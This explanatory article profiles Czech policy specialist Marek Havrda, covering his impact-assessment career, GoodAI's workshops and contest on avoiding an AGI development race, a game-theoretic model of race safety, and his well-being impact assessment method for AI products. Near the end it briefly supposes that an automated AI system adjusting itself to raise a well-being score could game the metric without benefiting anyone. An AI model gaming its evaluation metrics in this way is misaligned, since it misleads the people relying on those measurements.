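# Marek Havrda: from social policy research to AI policy at GoodAI and Czech government

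## What training and early posts led Marek Havrda from social policy to AI?

Marek Havrda is a Czech social policy specialist who moved into artificial intelligence (AI) governance in 2016, when he began working with GoodAI, a research company in Prague. In early 2022 he became Deputy Minister for European Affairs in the Czech government. His background was in evaluating public policy, which involves estimating what a law or programme will do, to whom, and at what cost, while many of the people who wrote about the long-term risks of AI in those years had trained in computing or philosophy.

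Most public information about Havrda's earlier career comes from short profiles published by conferences where he spoke. The fullest is the Prague European Summit's *Marek Havrda*, from about 2022. The Summit has a tie to him, since EUROPEUM, a think tank in which he had held a leading post, was one of its two organisers in 2017, according to the Summit's summary of that year. Speakers usually supply such profiles themselves. The profiles are fair evidence of where he worked but weaker evidence of how much he did there, and they contain very few dates.

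### Education

Havrda studied at Charles University in Prague, where he earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in economics, a master's in international studies, and a doctorate in sociology in the public and social policy track. The Prague European Summit also lists a master's in sociology from Lancaster University and the Central European University, a Master in Public Administration from Warwick Business School, and a diploma in business–government relations from Georgetown University. He was a Fulbright visiting scholar at Johns Hopkins University. He studied at Warwick on a Chevening scholarship, which the British government gives to students from abroad. ITAPA's *Marek Havrda*, an undated profile for a Slovak conference, also lists a George Soros scholarship.

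The Czech Government Legislative Council's annual report for 2014, *Výroční zpráva o činnosti Legislativní rady vlády za rok 2014*, confirms his main degrees. It lists him as "Mgr. et Mgr. Marek Havrda, MA, MPA, Ph.D.", which covers two Czech master's degrees, a foreign one, the Warwick degree and the doctorate. He had therefore finished his doctoral studies by the time of that report.

Public and social policy is the study of how states decide on matters such as pensions, schools and health care, and whether those decisions work. FSV UK, the university's Faculty of Social Sciences, admits graduates of any master's programme to the doctorate, though it expects mostly social scientists. Candidates submit a written dissertation plan, take compulsory courses and electives close to their topic, spend time abroad or work with foreign colleagues, and sit a state examination. None of Havrda's profiles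 gives the title of his dissertation or lists a publication from these years.

### Companies, a think tank and the European Commission

Havrda first worked in industry, at multinational telecom and materials companies that the profiles don't name. He then held leading posts in think tanks, including EUROPEUM, an independent institute in Prague that researches European integration and advises on Czech and European policy.

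The post that matters most for his later work was at the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, where he contributed to impact assessments of new legislation. The Prague European Summit lists his policy areas as health and consumer protection, while a June 2018 conference profile, also titled *Marek Havrda*, lists information society and consumer protection. He may well have worked on all three. "Information society" was the Commission's name for its policy on telecoms, the internet and digital services, so if the 2018 profile is right, he had dealt with technology regulation well before GoodAI.

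He did not resign from the Commission when he left Brussels. The 2018 profile, ITAPA's profile and *Marek Havrda*, an undated entry in the OECD's directory of AI experts, all describe him as on long-term personal leave while he worked for GoodAI.

All but the OECD entry mention a second speciality from the Commission years, the use of behavioural economics in policymaking. In standard assessments of a policy, economists assume that people compare their options and choose what serves them best. Behavioural economists study, largely through experiments, where people depart from this. People tend to stay with the default option. They also give too much weight to immediate costs and rewards, and skip information that is long or badly placed.

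This difference matters when drafting consumer law. A rule requiring lenders to disclose every term of a loan protects borrowers if they read the terms and shop around, as the standard assumption holds. If most borrowers never get past the first page, the rule costs lenders money and protects almost nobody. A one-page summary or a ban on pre-ticked boxes may do more. Such effects vary considerably between settings, so behavioural economists push for trials before a rule takes effect everywhere. It is not clear from Havrda's profiles which of these tools he used, or on which laws.

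### Back in Prague

Havrda returned to the Czech Republic in 2012 and worked on several projects based on behavioural science. One was neopas.com, a start-up that connected behavioural science with information technology, according to the June 2018 profile, the only one to mention it.

He also helped found Schola Empirica, an organisation that promotes evidence-based teaching methods. ITAPA calls him its founder, while the Prague European Summit calls him a co-founder, which is the safer description. He advised two Czech ministries. At the Ministry of Education, Youth and Sports, he advised on EU structural funds, which the Union spends on its poorer regions. At the Ministry of Finance, he led the impact assessment for what the Prague European Summit describes, without naming it, as a major legislative initiative.

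### How an impact assessment works

An impact assessment is a structured study of the effects of a law, programme or technology, which analysts carry out before it starts (*ex ante*) or afterwards (*ex post*). An assessment of a draft law is usually called a regulatory impact assessment (RIA). According to a training manual for officials from the Czech Office of the Government (Úřad vlády ČR, 2017), the assessment shows politicians the advantages and drawbacks of each option, based on evidence of its likely effects, and the politicians then decide.

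For example, the Czech Ministry of Finance wanted a 2014 bill to let the state exchange bank account data with other countries for tax purposes. The ministry was responding to FATCA, an American law that requires foreign banks to report the accounts of US taxpayers.

The official who writes the assessment first describes what is going wrong, whom it affects, and what would happen if the state did nothing. Evaluators call that last part the counterfactual, and every later estimate depends on it. Doing nothing would have left Czech banks outside the American scheme, where they faced a 30% tax on payments from US sources that would have shut them out of much of the international market.

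The official then sets out the options, which should include leaving the law as it is and, where possible, a remedy that doesn't require a new law. The official next identifies the groups each option would affect and consults them. For the account data bill, these were mainly banks and other financial institutions, their clients, and the tax administration.

The official then estimates the costs and benefits for each group, in money where the data allow it. In this case, the ministry put the cost to the tax administration at 25 million crowns, a little under a million euros, but gave no figure for financial institutions. Komise RIA, the government board that reviews such assessments, expected the institutions' costs to be considerable. It asked the ministry to work them out with the banking association and add at least an estimate.

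The last step is monitoring, in which officials decide in advance what they will measure, and when, to learn whether the law does what they promised. The Czech government did not approve a uniform procedure for reviewing laws already in force until 2023, and it took effect in 2025, according to Komise RIA's report on that year, *Jednání pracovní komise Legislativní rady vlády pro hodnocení dopadů regulace*. The board evaluated two such reviews in 2025.

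### The board that checks the assessments

Havrda joined this board on 1 October 2014. It is a working commission of the Government Legislative Council, an advisory body that appoints the board's members and examines bills before ministers vote on them. Havrda has no known link to the opinion on the account data bill.

The government set up the board in November 2011, partly because the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, had urged its members to have someone independent check the quality of impact assessments. Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden already had such bodies. The board's report on 2013, Komise RIA's *Hodnocení dopadů regulace*, describes three points at which the board takes part in making a law. When the government plans its legislation for the year, the board recommends which bills need a full assessment. While a ministry is writing an assessment, the board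 can advise on method. When the ministry submits the finished text, members review it and can send it back before the bill reaches the government. They judge the analysis rather than the politics of the bill, and look for evidence behind each claim, a record of who was consulted and with what result, the sources of the data, and a real comparison with other workable options.

The Legislativní rada vlády reported that the board reviewed 65 assessments in 2014. It passed 24 without comment, 30 after additions and 3 after a thorough rewrite, and gave a negative opinion on 8. In four of those cases, the ministry had not sent in a revised text.

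A negative opinion from the board is not binding, and the government approved two of the six bills that the board opposed in 2013. Ministries could also avoid the review, because members of parliament can propose bills without an impact assessment. The board's chairman at the time, the economist Michal Mejstřík, complained in the Komise RIA report that ministries were increasingly passing their drafts to friendly members for this reason. Only 102 of the 267 bills and government decrees put forward in 2013 came with an assessment. Mejstřík warned of more laws with serious unforeseen effects, citing the Czech subsidies for solar panels as a precedent.

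The board found that ministries sometimes wrote assessments to justify an option they had already chosen, which defeats the purpose of comparing options. Ministries also asked for exemptions when a bill was a declared political priority. In its 2014 review, the board argued that an honest assessment is still useful after the political choice, because it can reveal unstated assumptions and side effects that the politicians had not considered. This argument is sound, though analysis done at that stage will often come too late to change the decision. In 2025 the head of the Legislative Council still granted 60 of 63 requests for exemptions.

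It is hard to tell how much of the board's work Havrda did himself. Membership is part-time. The board held 11 meetings in 2014, and ordinary members received 200 crowns an hour, then about seven euros. One or more members act as rapporteur for each bill and prepare the board's opinion. Úřad vlády ČR's *Jubilejní jednání Komise RIA* (2019), a presentation for the board's hundredth meeting, counts 674 opinions on 508 drafts since 2012. It gives individual figures for three rapporteurs, who had between 67 and 137 opinions each, and Havrda is not among them. He was still a member in about 2022, according to the Prague European Summit. Even a modest share of the work would have exposed him to bills on taxes, energy, schools and waste, and repeatedly shown him how assessments go wrong when their writers also want the measure to pass.

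### GoodAI

None of the profiles explains how Havrda came to GoodAI. The start-up neopas.com was the closest of his earlier ventures to GoodAI's work, but it was primarily a behavioural science project. He could offer an AI company experience in working out the social effects of something that does not exist yet.

Marek Rosa, a Slovak programmer and entrepreneur, founded GoodAI in Prague in 2014 with $10 million of his own money and announced it publicly a year later. He already ran Keen Software House, the studio behind the computer game *Space Engineers*. GoodAI aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company also calls general AI. An AGI is a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, unlike a program built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising faces. It could in principle learn a new job as a person does, whether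 in accounting, medicine or research, including AI research.

The effects of general AI are hard to evaluate because it could take on any intellectual work, which would affect everyone, and there are no past cases from which to estimate them. Someone assessing a tax bill, by contrast, can name the groups it will affect and find data on most of them. Rosa's stated mission added another difficulty, because GoodAI was to develop general AI that was safe, and to do it as fast as possible, while other companies were trying to get there first.

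## What did Havrda do at GoodAI, and what did its work on an AI race conclude?

From 2016, Havrda worked on policy rather than technology at GoodAI. In March 2018, GoodAI called him its Strategy Advisor when announcing his appearance at an AI summit run by the news outlet POLITICO. By the time he left, he was AI Policy and Social Impact Director, though it is unclear when his title changed.

The date he left GoodAI is also uncertain. One speaker profile puts it in 2021, while GoodAI's *New Horizons*, a farewell notice dated 3 February 2022, announced that he had left to become a deputy minister. Both may be right, since companies often announce departures weeks later.

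In the notice, GoodAI credits Havrda with driving its research into AI's long-term effects on society and with bringing social scientists and humanities scholars into discussions with AI developers. Employers tend to be generous in such notices, and GoodAI doesn't identify any study there as his. The best evidence of his work on an AI race is a 2017 report he wrote with five other people.

### The Prague workshop

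On 29 May 2017 the AI Roadmap Institute held a workshop at GoodAI's head office in Prague on how developers could avoid racing each other to general AI. Six people attended. Havrda, Olga Afanasjeva and Martin Poliak came from GoodAI, Martin Holec from Masaryk University in Brno, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which studies threats to human survival. Jan Feyereisl worked for both GoodAI and the institute. GoodAI had founded the institute to collect and compare roadmaps, which are diagrams of how AI might develop and what people might do about it. GoodAI describes the institute as independent, but the two clearly worked closely together.

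The same six people wrote *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl et al., 2017), which GoodAI posted on 6 September and again on 2 November. They did not record who contributed what, so the size of Havrda's share is unknown.

The main risk described in the report is that the first general AI would improve so fast, perhaps exponentially, that no rival could ever catch up. Being first would then be worth almost everything. Safety work is slow and tedious, so a developer who thinks a rival is close has a reason to cut it, and the winning system may well be one that nobody tested properly.

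Most of this depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. If that advantage were small or temporary, a slower and more careful developer could still do well, and the pressure to cut corners would be closer to that in an ordinary market.

### Two ways to draw a roadmap

Afanasjeva and colleagues used two methods to draw possible futures. In the simpler one, an arrow representing time runs down the page through a series of situations. Around each situation, they placed the people and organisations with the most influence on it, the actions those people and organisations could take, and the factors that add risk. Their example covers the period before anyone has built an AGI.

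The other method produces a branching diagram. Each node is a situation, and each link is a decision by a company, a government or a rogue actor. GoodAI had drawn its example before the workshop. It starts when a hypothetical company, C1, builds the first AGI, and follows the choices that C1 and others then face. Traffic-light colours mark how good or bad each outcome is. The group presented the branches as a few vivid examples from a much larger range. The diagram can help someone notice a choice they had overlooked, but it can't show which future is most likely because the branches carry no probabilities.

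The group treated the periods before and after the first AGI as separate problems. Many developers can still change course before it exists, but afterwards one of them has a technology that the others lack. The workshop focused on the earlier period because the participants thought a race should be prevented.

They also disliked dividing roadmaps into short-term and long-term, and suggested working with probabilities. They asked what a roadmap would look like if general AI had a 25% chance of arriving within 15 years and a 75% chance of arriving between 15 and 400 years from now. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The group worried that developers with different expectations would behave differently. Repeated false alarms could also damage trust between developers, safety researchers and investors, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf, and leave people unprepared for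 a rogue developer who really was close to general AI.

### What the group proposed

Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended starting with cooperation that requires little of competitors, such as training talent together or having safety researchers work with industry, so that trust could build gradually. They suggested working on safety problems that matter now and will also matter for AGI, such as understanding how a system reaches its decisions. Companies that disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree to work on these problems.

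They wanted safety research to be open and alliances to admit new members step by step. Their most original idea was an "AI safety helpline", a free service that any developer could consult without revealing who they were or what they were building.

The group called the workshop "step 0" and considered the problem largely unsolved. They wanted an incentive strong enough to steer even unknown developers towards safe AI, but did not find one. A helpline makes safety easier for developers who want it, but a secretive developer in a hurry can choose not to use it.

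### Testing the argument against the model

Afanasjeva and colleagues supported the claim that a race makes disaster more likely by citing *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper is a useful test of the proposals from Afanasjeva's group because it shows which changes to a race raise or lower the danger.

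In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

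A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level follows a simple rule:

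*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams.

Suppose that the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, which means that the leader's success is worth nothing to the second team. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.2. The second team would prefer the resulting chance of success, almost 20%, to letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety level to 0.3, at which point the second team could win only by dropping all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.6 and the risk would fall to 40%.

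Every team in the model wants to avoid disaster, but the winner still accepts a 70% chance of one. This makes one of the more hopeful passages in *Avoiding the Precipice* less reassuring. There, the group reasoned that any sensible developer would want to prevent harm, and that even a malicious one would presumably not want to harm themselves.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk over all the capabilities that the teams might have. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With *µ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

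| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More knowledge raises the risk in both two-team columns. For example, two strong teams might have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8 and an enmity of 1. If each knows only its own capability, each expects to be ahead and has little reason to take risks. The equilibrium safety level is then half a team's capability, so the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.95 and a 5% chance of disaster. If each also knows the other's capability, they can see that only 0.1 separates them, and the winner's safety level falls to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

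The pattern has exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are still always at least as safe as either. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that teams need to reach any agreement.

The model supports several of the Prague group's proposals. Cooperation that builds trust should lower enmity, and halving enmity in the two-team race cuts the risk from 42% to 23% when everything is public. Open safety research could help as much by reducing how much precautions slow a team down. Halving the slowdown for a given level of safety would have the same effect as doubling *µ*, which also lowers the risk to 23%. The anonymous helpline looks particularly good, since it would spread knowledge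 about safety without showing anyone who is ahead.

Sharing staff or comparing progress is riskier, because it can show close rivals how close they are. Afanasjeva and colleagues, citing the Oxford paper, cautioned more generally that some kinds of cooperation that seem sensible might make AI development less safe, but didn't say which.

Later research complicates the case for secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. It finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues probably reached a different conclusion because the teams in their Oxford model choose a safety level and have no agreement to keep. Firms that have to restrain themselves over a long period need some way to tell whether the other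 is cheating.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants took account of their opponent's last move and of who was ahead, and that those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making in a company, but the result fits the idea that a visible gap changes how much risk people take. Overall, the case for reducing hostility between developers is considerably stronger than the case for either general openness or general secrecy.

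### From Tokyo to a public contest

GoodAI and the AI Roadmap Institute held another workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote the report on it, and Havrda is not on their list of 14 participants. The discussion moved from avoiding a race towards managing one, partly because competition can focus people's efforts and bring out the best solutions.

Rosa and colleagues also doubted that a winner-takes-all race had begun. They worked on the assumption that companies in 2017 were competing to build better narrow AI, systems for particular tasks, and that a widely recognised race for a decisive form of AGI might start in about 15 years. They argued that coming second would have to be acceptable. In the Oxford model, this means lowering enmity by giving the losers a share of the benefits.

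The workshops fed into "Solving the AI Race", a public contest that GoodAI ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. It was a round of the General AI Challenge, a series of competitions for which GoodAI had set aside $5 million. GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* records 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 entries. Entrants could propose a policy or a way of analysing the problem, among other things.

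GoodAI's staff read all the entries and passed an anonymous shortlist to a panel of judges, who gave each one a score from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

- **Impact:** how much it could improve the chances of a good future for humanity
- **Feasibility:** how practical it would be to carry out
- **Acceptance:** how likely the people and organisations involved would be to agree to it
- **Integrity:** how ethical it was, including whether it put anyone at a disadvantage
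- **Novelty:** whether anyone had suggested it before

Six entries shared $15,000. The top three, at $3,000 each, were Kesavan Athimoolam's proposal for mitigating the problems of a race, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's classification of global solutions to AI safety, and Ehrik Aldana's theory of international coordination. The runners-up, at $2,000 each, were David Klimek's framework for managing risk, Gordon Worley's plan for self-regulation, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho's proposal for a guild of AI engineers.

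The judges did not think any entry offered a complete solution. Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, described the round as a first stage meant to gather a wide range of ideas, and planned to test later proposals for robustness. Rosa was a judge, but Havrda's role in the contest is unclear.

### Berlin and the international work

In 2018, Havrda attended a workshop in Berlin that GoodAI organised with the Aspen Institute Germany and the Estonian embassy. GoodAI's *Report from Future with AI Workshop, Berlin* (2018) lists 12 people, including staff from Microsoft, Reuters and the German armed forces' planning office. It summarises the discussion without attributing views to anyone, so it does not show what Havrda argued.

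The participants first discussed why anyone would cooperate. They thought individuals might cooperate in return for some control over AI, perhaps through a digital bill of rights, and that companies and states would want a share of the wealth and knowledge and would fear being left behind. That fear is a weak basis for cooperation because it is just as much a reason to race.

The group expected AI to automate much manual and intellectual work, but thought some tasks would remain hard to automate for a long time, such as bicycle repair, which requires fine motor skills. They expected more paid work in which human contact matters, such as nurses spending more time with patients. They also raised the idea of a global AI fund to pay for a basic income.

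The last topic was "doomsday discourse". The participants wanted people to discuss the risks, but feared that frightening news coverage would cause panic and hold back AI development. They hoped for more positive accounts of the future alongside the bad scenarios. This is slightly at odds with *Avoiding the Precipice*, which had warned of a potential catastrophe a year earlier. The two are consistent if the aim is to describe the danger in enough detail for people to act on it, which was roughly the roadmaps' purpose.

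According to GoodAI's farewell notice, Havrda represented the company in the OECD's network of AI experts, among other places, and his entry in the OECD's directory supports this. GoodAI also credits him with helping to develop a European Commission report, *Humans and Societies in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, as part of his efforts to get human agency and civil and political freedoms into international texts. It is not known how much of the report was his work.

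### Do rival developers cooperate now?

Rival developers now discuss slowing down far more openly than they did in 2017, but most of what they have done is voluntary or still a proposal. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and audits in September. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but called for laws that would require outside testing and limit how fast companies use AI to build better AI. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes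 relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks on its own. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, while Anthropic's other research continues.

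## How would his method for assessing AI's effects on well-being work?

Havrda developed a method for measuring how AI products affect the people who use them or live around them. He worked on it with Bogdana Rakova, who worked on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture. Their 2020 paper, *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, adapted the impact assessment used for laws to AI systems.

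A well-being impact assessment measures an AI system's effects on people's living conditions and quality of life. Havrda and Rakova called their version the enhanced well-being impact assessment (EWIA) because it also covers ethical principles such as privacy and fairness. They based it on a standard that was published the same year.

### The standard behind the method

IEEE 7010-2020 is a 95-page document from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) on assessing how AI affects human well-being. The IEEE is a professional body that also publishes technical standards, such as those for Wi-Fi. It classes the document as a "recommended practice", which is firmer than a guide but less strict than a full standard. Companies use it voluntarily.

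*IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and two colleagues, 2020) explains how the standard of the same name works. All four belonged to the working group that wrote the standard. It divides well-being into twelve domains: affect (people's positive and negative feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. It offers sample indicators for each, taken from established surveys and indices.

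A company starts with an internal analysis. Its staff write down what the system is, what need it meets, who will use it (including unintended users), who else it might affect, and what good or harm is likely. They then ask users and other affected people about the same things, in interviews or focus groups. A firm selling software to schools, for example, should talk to pupils, teachers, parents and administrators.

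The company uses the answers to pick indicators and arranges them in a dashboard, recording where each one came from and why it was included. It collects data from the people the system affects and from a statistically similar comparison group, both before people start using the system and at intervals afterwards. It then looks for changes, improves the product and repeats the cycle. Schiff and colleagues admit that attributing a change to one product is hard, and they had no case studies in 2020.

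The Prague European Summit lists Havrda as a co-author of the standard. IEEE (2020) names only the working group's chair, Laura Musikanski, on the standard's page, and the University of the West of Scotland's catalogue credits an IEEE committee. Neither lists the group's members, so neither confirms nor rules out his role. The OECD's directory of AI experts describes him as a contributor to *Ethically Aligned Design*, guidelines from the same IEEE initiative, which makes some involvement plausible. Groups of volunteers write IEEE standards, so "co-author" could mean anything from drafting chapters to commenting on them.

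### From principles to measurements

By 2019 more than 20 companies had published principles or policies for responsible AI, according to *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020). Many of the principles were too vague to act on. Google's included "Be socially beneficial", which gives an engineer little idea of what to do differently. It was also unclear who should act on them. Engineers might focus on the quality of one product and expect managers to think about society, while ethicists advising them might have no real influence.

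Havrda and Rakova wanted to make such principles measurable. In their process, a company first identifies the groups its system could affect and works out the likely effects with them, consulting academics and human rights groups as well as users. It chooses metrics for each effect, puts them on a dashboard, and measures them before release and for as long as the system is in use. The same groups return regularly to replace metrics that no longer fit and add ones for unforeseen effects.

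Most of this is close to IEEE 7010. The main addition is a set of eight principles, which a review by Fjeld and colleagues had found recurring across 36 documents on AI ethics. Havrda and Rakova suggested what an assessor might look at under each, stressing that these were only illustrations:

| Principle | What an assessor could look at |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Whether users know which personal data the system collects and how it uses them; whether it stores only what it needs |
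| Accountability | Whether development teams keep proper records of their work, as part of their performance reviews |
| Safety and security | An index of technical and organisational precautions; how safe people feel in daily life |
| Transparency and explainability | Whether users know what the system is meant to achieve |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | How well the training data represent the local population; whether people feel discriminated against |
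| Human control of technology | How easily users can opt out of an automated decision or have a person review it |
| Promotion of human values | Satisfaction with life, psychological well-being and inequality |
| Professional responsibility | No separate metric, since the whole assessment is meant to make developers consider long-term effects |

Several of these metrics depend on what people notice or feel. This is useful for assessing a driverless car, because residents who are afraid to cross the road are worse off even if no car has hit anyone. But perceptions can be a poor guide to the facts. A company may collect far too much data even if users know exactly what it collects, so the awareness metric should be used with the check on what the system stores.

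Metrics also inherently lead to gaming, as Havrda and Rakova concede. A company that judges its engineers by whether they complete their documentation will get complete documentation, but it may not be honest. Havrda and Rakova propose to keep revising the metrics with the people affected, and to use the assessment alongside ethics codes, certification and other checks. Revision makes any one metric harder to game for long, but the company still has a motive to look good. The Czech board on which Havrda sat had seen the same problem in ministries' assessments.

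### An AI assistant for parents

Havrda and Rakova's main example is a fictional multinational, Company X, which is developing an AI assistant to help parents educate and entertain their children. The assistant suggests games to play together and texts to read aloud, and finds online content for the children. The company hopes to help disadvantaged families in particular. It also sees a risk that parents could spend less time with their children and that the children could become addicted to screens.

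The company plans a pilot in one city. It consults regulators, the local government, nurseries, kindergartens, civil society groups and parents, but not the children, who have the most at stake. Nursery staff could report on how the children are doing, but only on those who attend.

Havrda and Rakova do not develop the example into a finished dashboard. A plausible one would include the minutes a day that parents and children spend together, the children's screen time by type, and the parents' satisfaction with life. It would also show whether parents know what the assistant records and how easily they can turn off its suggestions. Because the company's main hope concerns disadvantaged families, the dashboard would need separate figures for them.

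Collecting all this data means recording a good deal about family life, so the assessment itself creates a privacy risk. Havrda and Rakova recognise this and want the process to include rules for handling the data. They leave the wider problem of trade-offs, such as between safety and privacy, to later research.

### Isolating the assistant's effect

If parents in the pilot city spend less time with their children after the launch, the cause may be the assistant, the weather or longer working hours. The company therefore needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the assistant.

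Havrda and Rakova look first to the randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the system, so that any other differences between the groups are down to luck. They also suggest comparing two similar regions, only one of which has the system. The following figures, which are invented, show how the second approach works:

| Shared parent–child time, minutes a day | Before | After | Change |
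|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot city | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| Comparison city | 88 | 87 | −1 |

The estimated effect is the change in the pilot city minus the change in the comparison city, or −10 − (−1) = −9 minutes a day. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The estimate is correct only if shared time in the pilot city would also have fallen by one minute without the assistant. The two cities can start at different levels, but without the assistant, shared time would have to change by the same amount in both. If a large employer in the pilot city lengthened its shifts and reduced families' shared time by an average of six minutes a day, the assistant's real effect was only −3 minutes, and the table would not show the mistake. Surveying more families in the same two cities would not fix this. Adding more cities would help, as would measuring shared time several times before the launch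 to see whether it had been changing at the same rate in both cities.

Spillovers cause a different error. Parents in the comparison city might hear about the assistant and start using it, which could reduce their shared time too. If that explains the whole one-minute fall there, the true effect is −10 minutes and the comparison understates it. Randomly choosing families within one city deals with the employer's longer shifts, since these would affect both groups, but it makes spillovers more likely because parents at the same nursery swap advice.

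The average can also hide opposite effects. If a third of families gained 3 minutes and the rest lost 15, the average would still be −9. If the families that gained were the disadvantaged ones, the company would have achieved its main aim while leaving most of its users with less time together. Havrda and Rakova want assessors to check for such differences between groups, but someone still has to decide which result matters more.

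Even a correct estimate might be a poor measure of well-being. Shared time is easy to count, but the company cares about how the children develop and how happy the families are. Losing nine minutes of television in the same room is very different from losing nine minutes of reading aloud. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), most existing measures of well-being have a similar weakness because they rely on correlates, which tend to accompany well-being but don't necessarily cause it.

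Timing is another problem. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Positive AI* that well-being changes slowly while developers update AI systems quickly. If the effects on children take two years to appear, Company X may be selling a very different assistant by then.

Effects on democracy are even harder to attribute. Havrda and Rakova give the example of echo chambers, in which algorithms mostly show people opinions they already hold, and acknowledge that the causal links are unclear. A company can run an A/B test, giving only some users a new recommendation system, to learn how it changes what they read or believe. But both groups vote in the same elections and hear the same politicians, so the company can't use the test to measure the system's effect on the country. Havrda and Rakova argue that complexity is no reason to stop investigating, and list social cohesion and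 democracy as subjects for future work. That is reasonable, but their method remains strongest on effects within a family or a city.

### Who would run the tests

Few companies could do all of this alone, because it takes expertise in many fields, contact with many different groups, and money. Havrda and Rakova therefore proposed a shared testing system, which governments or non-profit organisations would help build and offer for free. The system would help a company decide which data to gather, how often, and how to analyse them. Outside bodies could check the quality of the work. Havrda and Rakova suggested that institutions with high public trust, such as the OECD, IEEE or consumer organisations, might support the system.

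Companies would join voluntarily, mainly to protect their reputations and manage risk. A pilot could reveal a harm while it was still cheap to fix, and later measurements would show whether the fix had worked. Joining would also prepare a company for future laws. The system would protect trade secrets and initially give the results only to the company, to make participation safer. Governments could eventually use the evidence to design and test regulation.

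These motives are weakest when the harmful feature is also profitable. Parker (2026), in *Can AI Systems Be Designed to Support Human Autonomy and Societal Well-Being?*, recalls the whistleblower who alleged in 2021 that Meta knew its Facebook algorithms were promoting posts that worsened teenagers' anxiety and body image. The same algorithms kept people on the site, and Meta struggled to act. If the allegation is right, the company already had the kind of knowledge an assessment would provide. Confidential results would do little in such a case, because neither users nor regulators would learn of the harm.

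Havrda and Rakova report no trial of their method. They argue that setting up the shared system would let researchers validate the approach by checking its findings with other social science methods. A government or charity would therefore have to pay for the system before anyone knew how well it worked. A cheaper first step would be to test one product in a few cities.

### Havrda's later work

In *AI compass towards well-being* (January 2021), Havrda extended the idea from products to public spending. He observed that economics had so far been the main driver of automation, and proposed using AI to build scenarios of the future and compare their effects on well-being. Governments could then fund research into automating the tasks whose automation would most improve people's lives, and choose training and job creation schemes with employees' well-being in mind. Such scenarios are forecasts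 and have no comparison city, so they would be much less certain than the measurements in a pilot.

He returned to the measurement problem in a 2023 paper with Klocek on causality in well-being assessments and an open platform for carrying them out. Both subjects continue the 2020 proposal. Van der Maden and colleagues cite the paper when suggesting that AI systems that can assess their own effects on well-being might be able to maximise the benefits and minimise the harms. Havrda and Rakova had already raised the possibility of automating assessments, provided that people could still understand the findings. Automation would save money, but it would make gaming a more serious problem, because a system that adjusts itself to raise a well-being score may find ways to do so without making anyone better off.

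### UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took a related approach. In November 2021, its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, under which governments should introduce impact assessments that identify the benefits and risks of AI systems and ways to prevent and monitor harm.

UNESCO published a tool for this, the Ethical Impact Assessment, in 2023. It is mainly for public bodies buying AI systems. Officials first answer questions about what the system is for and whom it could affect, then work through the Recommendation's principles, such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. The tool consists largely of questions, while Havrda and Rakova's method depends on repeated measurements.

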